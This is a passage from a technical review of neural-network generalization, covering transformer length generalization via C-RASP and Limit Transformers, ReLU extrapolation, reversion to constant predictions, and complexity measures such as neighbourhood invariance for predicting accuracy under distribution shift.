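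This kind of sharing may also explain why the transformer succeeded on the AND, since searching for a 0 involves the same comparison at every position.

In full transformers, relative positions were not enough when the format made it unclear which symbols belonged together. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of a transformer to copy strings of one to five symbols. Both fit the training lengths, but the version with ordinary relative positions failed on strings of six to ten symbols. The other version, which also compared how far two symbols were from markers such as the equals sign, succeeded on the longer strings. After 200,000 steps of training on four-digit addition, it also added five-digit numbers with nearly perfect accuracy, though one extra digit is a modest test.

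A few long examples in the training data can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a rule that ignores the later coordinates no longer fits those examples.

### A complexity measure for every length

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves when a preference for low complexity leads to the right rule. For each n, its idealized learner starts with transformers that accept up to n symbols, keeps those that match the target on every input up to length n/2, and picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest among them.

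The complexity score adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, and the sizes of the weights. It also includes the term

Σ_j |p₁ᵀ KᵀQ p_j|²,

added up over all heads and layers. Here p_j is the code for position j, and K and Q are the matrices that determine attention. The term penalizes attention that depends on position alone, which discourages accidental links between distant positions that never occur together in short inputs.

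Longer inputs may need longer internal vectors to distinguish more positions, but the length of these vectors does not add to the score. The same algorithm can therefore have a bounded score however long the inputs become. The learner is restricted to transformers that use positions in the same way wherever the input starts in the context, which is another form of sharing across positions.

Huang and colleagues prove that this learner eventually generalizes, with bounded complexity, if and only if a single *Limit Transformer* computes the target at all lengths. A Limit Transformer is a mathematical object that represents a series of ever longer transformers as one algorithm. It can use positions only in restricted ways, such as through repeating patterns or links between nearby symbols.

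The proof works by eliminating wrong algorithms. A limit on complexity leaves finitely many algorithms, and each wrong one first fails at some input length, as 3A − B > 6 does at length 8. Once the training inputs are long enough to include all these first failures, only correct algorithms remain.

The researchers use C-RASP, a precisely defined relative of RASP-L, to find out which tasks qualify. A C-RASP program counts how many positions so far meet a condition, then adds, subtracts or compares the counts. For example, a program can check whether the input has more than two a's and more a's than b's. Every C-RASP program has a matching Limit Transformer, so the guarantee covers it. According to *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), C-RASP has become the standard formalism for this kind of transformer, and an extension called C\*-RASP has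 a similar guarantee.

No C-RASP program computes parity at every length, but one exists for any fixed maximum length. For strings of up to 50 symbols, it checks whether the number of a's is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. This takes 26 comparisons, and the program fails on a string of 52 a's. The program grows with the maximum training length, and a complexity score at a single training length would not reveal this growth.

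Copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers are also impossible for a Limit Transformer of the required kind. Huang and colleagues show that its outputs on the second half of an input depend on the first N symbols only through a summary of at most C log N bits, where C does not depend on N. Copying N arbitrary bits requires all N of them. If C were 10, for example, the summary of 1,024 bits could hold only 100 bits.

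The guarantee applies when the model fits all short inputs perfectly and the search finds nearly the lowest complexity. Ordinary training does not use this complexity score, but Huang and colleagues argue that standard random initialization tends to keep the position term small.

### Tests on regular languages

Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths of 101 to 150. The tasks included 17 *regular languages*, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. The researchers found C-RASP programs for 13 of these languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized on the 13 and failed on the four. But the researchers chose the training settings partly by accuracy on lengths up to 100, so the successes show what transformers can learn under favourable settings.

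In the largest test so far, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, 2026) trained transformers on 125 regular languages, again with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers had to track the machine's state after each symbol. Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training lengths for languages with a C-RASP program and collapsed soon after length 50 for the others.

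Yang and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program, so for these languages the prediction no longer depends on a researcher finding one.

They again selected networks in a way that favoured success. For each language, they took the settings that gave perfect accuracy at the training lengths and chose the ones that did best on the longest test strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random starts until five runs fit the training lengths perfectly, and reported the best of these in their main results. The failures are therefore strong evidence for the theory. The successes show that training can find a rule that generalizes, but they don't measure how often it does.

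### How long the training sequences must be

*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) estimates the length at which generalization begins, which Huang and colleagues' theorem does not. The estimate is for a learner that always picks the simplest program that fits its training data. If the target is a one-layer C-RASP program whose parameters have precision T, the learner generalizes once it has seen all strings up to a length of order T². The bound is much larger for a restricted class of two-layer programs.

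*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that for C-RASP as a whole, the training length needed to generalize grows faster than any computable function, so no computable formula can bound it. A guarantee that a learner will eventually generalize may therefore have no practical value. The paper also gives an exponential bound for C-RASP₊, a fragment that can express the same functions as transformers with fixed numerical precision.

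Zetzsche and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, bounded parity, which accepts a string if its number of a's is even and at most 2k. It has a C-RASP program for every k, so transformers should generalize to longer strings, yet in experiments they fail even for moderate k.

Zetzsche and colleagues explain the difference by program size. To check for more than k a's, a program only has to store k, which takes 7 binary digits for k = 64. Bounded parity takes 65 comparisons for the same k, and they prove that no program of size about log k can compute it in these fragments. They also prove that the number of training examples needed is at most exponential in program size. The simple count therefore needs a number of examples at most polynomial in k, while bounded parity may need a number exponential in k.

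In their experiments, k ranged from 2 to 64 and the longest test strings were up to three times as long as the training strings. Accuracy on the simple count never fell below 93.8 per cent, while the models failed on bounded parity at moderate k. This supports Zhou and colleagues' original emphasis on short programs, since it was not enough for a program to exist. But the bounds are upper limits, so they don't prove that bounded parity needs exponentially many examples. They also apply to a learner that checks every program up to a given size, which gradient descent does not do.

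## What ReLU networks compute far from their data

A sequence can leave the training support by getting longer, whereas a fixed-length list of real numbers can leave it because the numbers can grow without limit. Far enough out, a ReLU network's output continues in a straight line, which is about as simple as a function can be but can still be badly wrong.

### The last boundary on a ray

Choose any input x and follow the ray tx away from the origin as t grows. Every linear region is convex, so the ray can't leave a region and enter it again later. A finite network has finitely many regions, so the ray crosses finitely many boundaries. After the last one it stays in a single region, where the network computes an affine function Az + c. The output on the rest of the ray is

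f(tx) = t · Ax + c.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) uses this fact to study classifiers. Suppose the difference between the scores of two classes starts at zero and grows by 0.1 for each unit of t. After 100 units the difference is 10, and the softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.99995. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that ReLU classifiers almost always become this confident far from their data. The probabilities barely change with the input there, whether or not the answer is right, as in the confident mistakes of Novak and colleagues' networks.

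### Ten kinks on an endless line

Averages over the whole domain become ambiguous when inputs are unbounded. Suppose a network with one input has 10 kinks (points where its slope changes), all in [−1, 1]. It has 5 kinks per unit length on [−1, 1] but 0.05 on [−100, 100]. On [−a, a], for any a ≥ 1, the density is 5/a, so widening the interval can make it as small as we like without changing the function.

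The density over "the whole domain" therefore has no definite value until someone states a probe distribution, and no probability distribution gives equal weight to all real numbers. If the probe distribution has probability density p and the kinks are at k₁, …, k₁₀, the average kink density is

p(k₁) + p(k₂) + … + p(k₁₀).

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this is between 2.4 and 4.0, depending on where in [−1, 1] the kinks are. With a standard deviation of 100, it is 0.04. Estimates of local complexity depend on the probe distribution in the same way.

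The choice of interval can also reverse a comparison, as it did for x³ sin x and x. A second network with 20 kinks, spaced 10 apart from −95 to 95, has none in [−1, 1], so it is simpler than the first network on that interval. On [−100, 100], however, its kink density is twice the first network's. As the interval widens further, both densities approach zero but their ratio stays at 2, so the comparison reflects only the total number of kinks.

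On ever wider intervals, the mean absolute slope approaches the average of the absolute slopes of the two outermost pieces, so the limit doesn't depend on what the function does near its training data. The Lipschitz constant avoids this problem because it is the maximum absolute slope, which doesn't depend on the length of each piece, but it can't show where the function is steep.

### Straight lines and curved targets

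Counting regions proves that the output eventually becomes affine, but not how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, prove a rate for networks with one hidden layer in the *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) regime. In this idealized setting, the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights and trains in infinitesimally small steps. For every direction v there is a slope β such that

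|(f((t + h)v) − f(tv))/h − β| < ε

once t is of order 1/ε.

A hidden unit with weights w and bias b is on at the point tv, with t > 0, if w·v + b/t is positive. As t grows, b/t shrinks, and eventually the sign of w·v alone determines whether the unit is on. If v has length 1 and the weights and biases follow a standard normal distribution, the share of units that switch beyond t is arctan(1/t)/π, which is 3.2 per cent at t = 10 and 0.3 per cent at t = 100. An infinitely wide network may have no last boundary in direction v, but the remaining boundaries matter less and less as t grows.

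To test this, Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks on four kinds of target function with one, two or eight inputs. Training inputs came from boxes reaching 0.5 or 1 in each direction, or from spheres with those radii, and test inputs ranged as far as 10. The networks generally failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they extrapolated the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

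For each of more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings, the researchers also fitted straight lines to the predictions along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training support. More than 96 per cent of the fits had an R² above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight, although the researchers report in the main text that all of them did. A straight line fitted to x² between 1 and 11 has an R² of about 0.96, so the threshold rules out a quadratic curve, but not by a wide margin.

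A ReLU network can extrapolate poorly even when the target is linear, if its training data misses some directions. Xu and colleagues prove that if the training support contains a connected set with points in every direction from the origin, a network in the NTK regime converges to a linear target as the training set grows. A box around the origin meets this condition. When they fixed one coordinate at 0.1 during training, or allowed only positive values for some coordinates, the errors outside the training range were much larger. The fixed coordinate plays the same role as the frozen bits in the Boolean experiments.

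Newer tests support the main result. In *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ReLU networks had much smaller extrapolation errors on linear functions than on polynomials of degree 2 or 3. In *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Kim (2025) identifies an exception in the NTK regime, where extrapolation is quadratic at points close to the origin. The linear result therefore concerns distance from the origin, not distance from the data.

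Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to fit x² over [−3, 3]. All of them fit the curve almost exactly within that interval and diverged from it immediately outside. If a ReLU network continues along the tangent at x = 3, it computes 6x − 9, which gives 1,191 at x = 200, where the target is 40,000.

The results for other activation functions depended on how they behave at large values. The sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, returned about 1,100 at an input of 200 and 1,180 at −200. A single GELU unit grows on one side and is flat on the other, but the network had units facing both ways, so it grew in both directions.

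### When the straight line is right

The ReLU network has no kinks for a long way on either side of x = 200, and its slope there is almost constant. By any local measure it is as simple as a straight line, but its error at x = 200 is nearly 39,000. If the target had been 6x − 9 beyond the training range, the same network would have been exactly right. Low complexity far from the training data makes the network's output predictable, but its accuracy depends on whether the target follows the same line.

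The target |x| continues linearly on each side of its kink. According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network trained on data from both sides extrapolates |x| with almost no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth exactly, but after training on three teeth it misses the remaining 47, because the training data don't show where the other kinks are.

Xu and colleagues found the same dependence on form with other activation functions. Tanh networks could extrapolate a tanh target if the training range was wide enough. Networks with one hidden layer of squaring units extrapolated quadratics, but networks with four layers did not, because stacking these layers produces higher-order polynomials.

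Designers can also build the nonlinear part of a task into the architecture. For example, the shortest distance to a point in a road network can be found by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the road connecting it to the point, then taking the minimum of these sums. Xu and colleagues used graph networks with the minimum built in, so the trainable part only has to learn the sum. After training on graphs of 20 to 40 points, these networks did better on graphs of 50 to 70 points than versions that added up the neighbours' values.

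We can't tell from the training data alone which form is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares sin x with its Taylor polynomial of degree 9. They differ by less than 0.007 on [−π, π], but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. If we give a network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, every distant point has the same inputs as some point in the training range. The network can then continue the sine correctly, but this choice of inputs would be wrong if the polynomial were the true function.

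### Reverting to the best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, describe what seems to be a different pattern. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often approach a single constant. The constant is usually close to the *optimal constant solution*, the best prediction for someone who can't see the input:

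c\* = the c that minimizes the average of loss(c, y_i) over the training labels y_i.

The constant prediction that minimizes squared error on the training set is the mean label. For cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each class in the training set, so ten equally common classes each get a probability of 0.1.

The experiments covered eight datasets and three loss functions, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The shifts included blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects, and skin photographs from patients in other countries. A simple classifier, trained to distinguish each test set from the training data, measured how unfamiliar the test set was. A score of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated the two perfectly. As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant.

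Some of the networks predicted a standard deviation as well as a mean. Their predicted standard deviation grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the optimal constant requires, so shrinking outputs alone can't explain the pattern.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images because the only text dataset was Amazon reviews, and the researchers kept only the misclassified reviews from the shifted test set. Networks tend to be less confident about inputs they misclassify, so this selection could by itself bring the average prediction closer to the constant. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set drawn from one distinctive part of the training data would get a high unfamiliarity score, even if the network handled it well.

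Their explanation has two parts. First, the weights in later layers respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the training data, and the internal features of unfamiliar inputs mostly point in other directions. For example, a unit with weights (3, 0) and bias b gives 6 + b for the features (2, 0), but 0.3 + b for the features (0.1, 2), which are about as long. After this happens over several layers, the output depends mostly on the biases. Second, the biases alone produce an output close to the optimal constant.

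Kang and colleagues observed both parts in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. They found similar trends in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and in smaller networks with and without normalization layers.

They also report two exceptions. Adversarial MNIST images moved predictions away from the constant and made the internal features larger instead of smaller. In a network that predicts age from faces, blurring the image brought predictions closer to the constant, but adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, raised the predicted age. The researchers suggest that the network may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can still contain a strong version of a feature that the network uses.

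### Long rays and unfamiliar images

Xu and colleagues scaled inputs up to 20 times the training range, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed what an image shows while keeping its pixels within the usual limits. Doubling the brightness of a uniform medium-grey image turns every pixel white, so no image lies far out on a ray.

The networks in Kang and colleagues' proofs show that one function can both revert to a near-constant output for unfamiliar directions at ordinary input size and grow linearly in any direction at very large input size. These networks have no biases except one added to the output, and their inputs have length at most 1. Multiplying an input by a positive number t multiplies everything in the output except that bias by t. If an unfamiliar input of length 1 adds 0.01 to the bias, the output is almost equal to the bias. The same input scaled up 1,000 times adds 10,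 and the output keeps growing linearly as the input is scaled further.

Rocha and colleagues instead reconcile the results by type of network. They expect growth in regression networks with few inputs and no normalization, and reversion in networks with many inputs, normalization layers or a softmax. The number of inputs probably matters, because more inputs leave more directions that the training data don't cover. But a softmax isn't enough to cause reversion, since Hein and colleagues' classifiers approach certainty rather than the class shares. Kang and colleagues also found reversion in regression, so a softmax isn't necessary either.

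Normalization does change what happens on long rays. Layer normalization cancels the effect of multiplying all the values in a layer by t. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek and Whittle (2025) prove that a single such layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded at any distance from the data. In their experiments with ordinary networks, adding the layer largely prevented the uncontrolled growth they saw without it. But a bounded output need not be close to the optimal constant, and it can differ from one direction to another.

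*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) derives that predictions collapse to a constant on very unfamiliar rows in tabular foundation models, which are transformers that read a table of labelled examples and predict the label of a new row. The proof assumes that the model attends to all the examples almost equally when a row is very unfamiliar. Every such row then gets the same prediction, and accuracy equals the share of test rows with the predicted label. This assumption fits unfamiliar rows of ordinary size better than extreme ones, because scaling up a row's internal features would normally concentrate attention on a few examples.

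The constant can also depend on a small part of the training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finetuned versions of the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, varying only the answers they were trained to give to unfamiliar questions. As new questions became more unfamiliar, one version approached equal probabilities for all four answers, and another approached 50 per cent each for B and C.

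A predictable constant can be useful even where it is inaccurate. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible response in a ten-class image classification task. The reward was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the images became less familiar, the network's predictions approached these values, so choosing the response with the highest predicted reward led to more abstentions. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained and received a much lower reward on the least familiar images.

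## Complexity as a predictor of accuracy under distribution shift

Several of the experiments above removed part of the domain on purpose or moved inputs very far from the training data. Natural shifts are usually milder, such as reviews of a new kind of product or photographs from a new camera. A complexity measure might rank many models by their accuracy on the new data, estimate the accuracy of one particular model, or identify a property that researchers can change to raise accuracy. Evidence that a measure does one of these things isn't necessarily evidence that it does the others.

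### A hundred runs with the same test accuracy

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that accuracy on data similar to the training set can be a poor predictor of accuracy on other data. They took BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text, and finetuned it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

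All 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on new MNLI examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set on which common shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This gives the wrong answer when the first sentence is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, where the subject and object are swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent, while guessing would give 50.

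The small differences on MNLI say almost nothing about which runs are better. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the 9,815 examples on average, so they disagreed on 6.9 per cent. If each run's answers on the uncertain examples were independent chance, the standard deviation of accuracy would be at most

√(0.0345 / 9,815) ≈ 0.19 percentage points,

where 0.0345 is half the disagreement rate. The gap between the best and worst of 100 runs would then be up to about 0.9 points, not far below the 1.2 that McCoy and colleagues observed.

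*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reached a similar conclusion by finetuning the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times on a paraphrase task. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the paper estimates that the standard deviation on the whole distribution was only 0.21 points. The 15 per cent of runs that did best on the validation set were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set. The larger version of BERT was less stable, with an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points on the whole distribution, so runs don't always perform this similarly on familiar data.

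D'Amour and colleagues later called the general problem underspecification, in which several different solutions look equally good on the training data and the usual tests. Measuring the parameters can sometimes separate these solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 finding by Juneja and colleagues about the same 100 BERTs. The runs that did relatively well on the word-overlap examples and the runs that failed lay in separate basins of the loss, low-loss areas of parameter space with higher loss between them. Identifying which group generalizes still takes some labelled examples of the new kind.

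McCoy and colleagues compared accuracies, not complexity, so their result doesn't rule out that some measure of complexity near the data could predict accuracy under distribution shift. Two runs that give the same answers on MNLI could still respond differently to small changes in its sentences.

### Stability around the shifted inputs

Ng, Hulkund and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Neighborhood Invariance*, move the probes to the new data. They make ten altered copies of each shifted test input, for example by moving an image sideways or replacing some of the words in a review, and classify the copies together with the original. If G(x) is this set of 11 inputs, the *neighbourhood invariance* of the classifier f at x is

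μ(f, x) = the largest share of G(x) that f puts in a single class.

If the model assigns eight of the 11 inputs to one class and three to another, the invariance is 8/11, or 0.73. A model's score is the average invariance over all test inputs. Computing the score requires no labels or access to the model's weights.

Ng and colleagues tested the measure on 4,644 models and more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The models classified images, predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews, or judged sentence pairs from MNLI. The researchers compared the measure with average thresholded confidence, which sets a confidence threshold on familiar data and takes the share of new inputs above it as the predicted accuracy.

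The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each score and accuracy. This is the share of model pairs that the score puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order, so a value of 0.724 means that about 86 per cent of pairs are in the right order. RoBERTa is a model closely related to BERT.

| Models | Invariance, familiar data | Invariance, shifted data | Confidence, familiar data | Confidence, shifted data |
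|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifiers | 0.845 | 0.724 | 0.942 | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 and similar images | 0.793 | 0.768 | 0.682 | 0.544 |
| Digits | 0.733 | 0.642 | 0.844 | 0.682 |
| Review ratings, RoBERTa | 0.838 | 0.832 | 0.749 | 0.722 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.771 | 0.750 | 0.748 | 0.581 |

Under distribution shift, invariance lost less of its correlation with accuracy than confidence did, and it ranked models better on most tasks. Across mixed architectures, invariance still did better on the CIFAR-10 group, with a correlation of 0.837 against 0.685 for confidence, but confidence did better on both text tasks. For review ratings, the correlation across convolutional networks and RoBERTa models together was 0.588 for invariance and 0.663 for confidence.

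These results support measuring near the new data, but they don't show that it works better than measuring near the training data. Ng and colleagues tried only two other complexity measures, both norms of the weights, whose correlation with accuracy was close to zero or negative. They left out an earlier measure of stability around training images because it assumes that training and test data have the same distribution. They also didn't test the Jacobian norm, which predicted in-distribution generalization for Novak and colleagues. *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, lists the lack of such comparisons as a limitation. The researchers had trained many of the models themselves, so they could have computed a score at the training points and checked whether it ranked the models correctly on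 shifted data.

A complexity score computed from the training points would still give a model the same value regardless of the test data, so it couldn't predict that the model will do well on one new dataset and badly on another.

Estimating a single model's accuracy is harder than ranking many models. Ng and colleagues predicted each new model's accuracy from its invariance, using a straight line fitted to the invariance and accuracy of other models. Fitting the line requires labels. The average error was 1.3 percentage points for RoBERTa on reviews and 3.1 for the CIFAR-10 group. For ImageNet classifiers it was 11.9 points on ordinary shifts and 31.2 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers. The measure still ranked models fairly well on ImageNet-A, with a correlation of 0.586.

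The correlations are also weak evidence that more stability causes more accuracy. Ng and colleagues trained many of the text models with some random labels to get models of widely varying quality, and they report that most of their experiments needed this. Random labels could make a model both less stable and less accurate, which would produce a correlation even if stability had no effect on accuracy.

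### When a stable answer is wrong

Ng and colleagues expected invariance to fail as a predictor of accuracy far from the training data, because a classifier that gives every distant input the same label has an invariance of 1 however often it is wrong. They tested this with 200 small networks trained to tell whether a point lay inside or outside a sphere in 16 dimensions. All the training points lay near one pole. Invariance correlated well with accuracy close to that pole, hardly at all a quarter of the way to the opposite pole, and negatively near the opposite pole.

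This pattern was milder on real data. For RoBERTa, the correlation was still 0.816 on reviews of medicines, which none of the models had seen in training. On sentence pairs from clinical notes, it was between 0.46 and 0.54 for three ways of altering the text, but only 0.012 for random word replacement. For convolutional networks on the clinical notes, no method gave a correlation above 0.25.

The alterations must also leave the right answer unchanged. Flipping and cropping worked well for ImageNet but gave a correlation of −0.316 for digits, since a mirrored digit often isn't a digit. The BERT runs show a related problem. A model that only checks which words occur would be perfectly invariant to reordering, but it would get every swap of doctor and lawyer wrong.

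A larger comparison found such failures on several natural datasets. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods of predicting accuracy, including neighbourhood invariance, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which isn't on the same scale as Kendall's, and mixed different architectures. Among the results for neighbourhood invariance were:

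| Dataset | What changes | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | Backgrounds | 0.929 |
| ObjectNet | Camera position | 0.875 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 0.818 |
| iWildCam | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.540 |
| FMoW | Time and region of satellite images | 0.299 |
| Waterbirds | Birds on unusual backgrounds | −0.194 |
| Camelyon17 | Source of tissue images | −0.513 |
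| CheXpert | Patient group in chest X-rays | −0.786 |

Yu and colleagues report the correlation for 27 datasets. It was above 0.7 on 15 of them and negative on four. Four methods did best overall, though none worked on every dataset: neighbourhood invariance, average thresholded confidence, a method based on agreement between models, and one that compares predicted labels with the labels of familiar data.

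Waterbirds is an example of how the correlation between complexity and accuracy can change sign. In the training images, most water birds appear over water and most land birds over land. A network that has learned to recognize the background will classify a land bird over water as a water bird. Shifting the image a few pixels barely changes the background, so the wrong answer is stable. A network that looks at the bird may be more accurate but less stable, because the bird is smaller and easier to miss.

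Yu and colleagues also blame such misleading associations. When they tested the methods separately on each category of PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings and sketches, neighbourhood invariance always had a correlation of at least 0.76, so a narrow test set isn't enough to cause the failure. In their tests on ImageNet, the measure became less reliable as they corrupted the images more heavily, which agrees with the sphere experiment.

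*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites neighbourhood invariance as a measure that stays robust out of distribution where other methods fail. That claim is too general, given a correlation of −0.786 on chest X-rays.

### Coarse and fine detail between images

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* studies CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text. It measures complexity at points between familiar images and deliberately changes the networks. The paper argues that total sensitivity can't distinguish a complicated function from a simple one with large outputs, and proposes comparing sensitivity to coarse and fine detail instead.

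The measurement starts with two images from different classes. A Fourier transform splits each into low, middle and high frequencies, where low frequencies carry gradual changes in brightness and high ones carry fine texture. The researchers then move one band in small steps from its values in the first image to its values in the second, and leave the other bands alone. If z_q is the score for the image's class after q steps, the sensitivity to band k is

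S_k = E[ Σ_q |z_{q+1} − z_q| / ‖x₁^k − x₂^k‖ ],

where x₁^k and x₂^k are the parts of the two images in band k. The measure of simplicity bias is S_low/S_high, averaged over 2,000 pairs of images. It is higher for a network that responds mainly to coarse features.

To strengthen the bias in ResNets, the paper replaces each ReLU with a smoother function controlled by a parameter β. At β = 1 the function is the ordinary ReLU, and lower values round off its corner. The table shows a ResNet50 finetuned on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer sets of similar images. The corrupted images have blur, noise or other damage, and the attack is projected gradient descent.

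| β | S_low/S_high | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corrupted images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.59 | 96.0% | 90.2% | 86.0% | 79.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 96.2% | 90.9% | 86.0% | 79.5% | 40.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 96.4% | 91.4% | 87.7% | 81.3% | 28.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 26.6% |

Total sensitivity stayed between 0.31 and 0.32 throughout, so it didn't reflect the change. As the ratio increased, accuracy on the newer collections rose by one or two points, while accuracy under attack fell by about 15 points. Accuracy on corrupted images improved with a moderate increase in bias but fell with a larger one.

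The gains on the newer collections are small compared with the noise. An accuracy of 90 per cent on 2,000 images, roughly the size of each collection, has a standard error of about 0.7 points. The drop under attack is far too large to be noise. Varying a vision transformer's bias by rescaling its normalization layers produced the same pattern.

Results on iWildCam were less regular. The score there combines precision and recall over all animal species. With β = 0.9, the score at new camera locations rose from 27.5 to 30.9 for a ResNet101 but fell from 27.4 to 27.0 for the ResNet50. The vision transformer's score at new locations improved with both a stronger and a weaker bias than the original. The paper concludes that the transformer needs a weaker bias on this task, but it bases this on the average of the scores at familiar and new locations.

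Changing β gives stronger evidence of a causal effect than a correlation across existing models. But β works by making the activation function smoother, which may alter more than the balance of frequencies. The ratio is also a poor predictor of which of two architectures is more accurate. With ordinary ReLUs, the ResNet101 had a ratio of 0.57 and the ResNet50 had 1.59, yet the ResNet101 was more accurate on CIFAR-10 and both newer collections.

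### The cost of describing a rule

The best amount of simplicity bias also depends on how much training data there is. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating learning as a way of sending the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model p and then uses its predictions to encode the labels. The total length of this *two-part code* is

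J(p) = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the model and the sum runs over the training examples. A label to which the model gives probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a label it is certain of costs nothing if it is right.

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples N. A simple model with imperfect predictions therefore gives the shorter code when N is small, and a complicated model with better predictions can overtake it later. If the models cost ℓ_simple and ℓ_complex bits per label on average, they are equal at

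N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (ℓ_simple − ℓ_complex).

To test this, Marty and colleagues built a task much like Teney and colleagues' shortcut experiment. A network classifies handwritten digits by whether they are at least 5, and each image's colour is also related to the answer. Marty and colleagues studied two versions of this task.

**More data helps.** The shape of the digit always determines the label, and colour gives the right answer in 75 per cent of the images. Encoding each label therefore takes 0.81 bits using colour and none using shape. If the rule for shape took 2,000 more bits to describe than the rule for colour, shape would give the shorter total description after about 2,500 images.

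**More training data can reduce accuracy in a new environment.** Here 15 per cent of the labels were flipped, so a network that predicts them from the digit's shape still needs 0.61 bits to encode each label. Each image comes from one of two environments in which the colours have opposite meanings, and a column of pixels at its edge contains one of 50 random patterns for that environment. A network that memorizes all 100 patterns can identify the environment and then read the label from the colour without error. If describing this network took 30,000 more bits than describing one that recognizes digits, memorizing would give the shorter total description above about 49,000 images. The network would then rely on patterns that are useless in a new environment.

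The bit counts for the models in these examples are only illustrations. Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) with *prequential coding*, which trains a network on a growing share of the data and, at each stage, measures its loss on the next block of examples. The estimate is the sum of these losses minus the final network's total loss on the same examples. Suppose the loss is 1, 0.6 and 0.3 bits per label on three blocks of 100 examples, and the final network's loss is 0.2 bits per label on each block. The estimate is 80 + 40 + 10 = 130 bits. By this definition, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

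They estimated this length separately for colour, shape and patterns by training networks on versions of the data in which only one of these features was informative. They then predicted the number of images at which an ordinary network would switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across experiments that varied the noise and the number of patterns. Because the researchers set both themselves, this is evidence that these properties of the data cause the switch. However, real networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump.

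The experiments used small fully connected networks and 32 × 32 pixel images, because prequential coding requires training a new network for every point on the curve. Marty and colleagues also assume that no two candidate models share features, which is rarely true of natural data.

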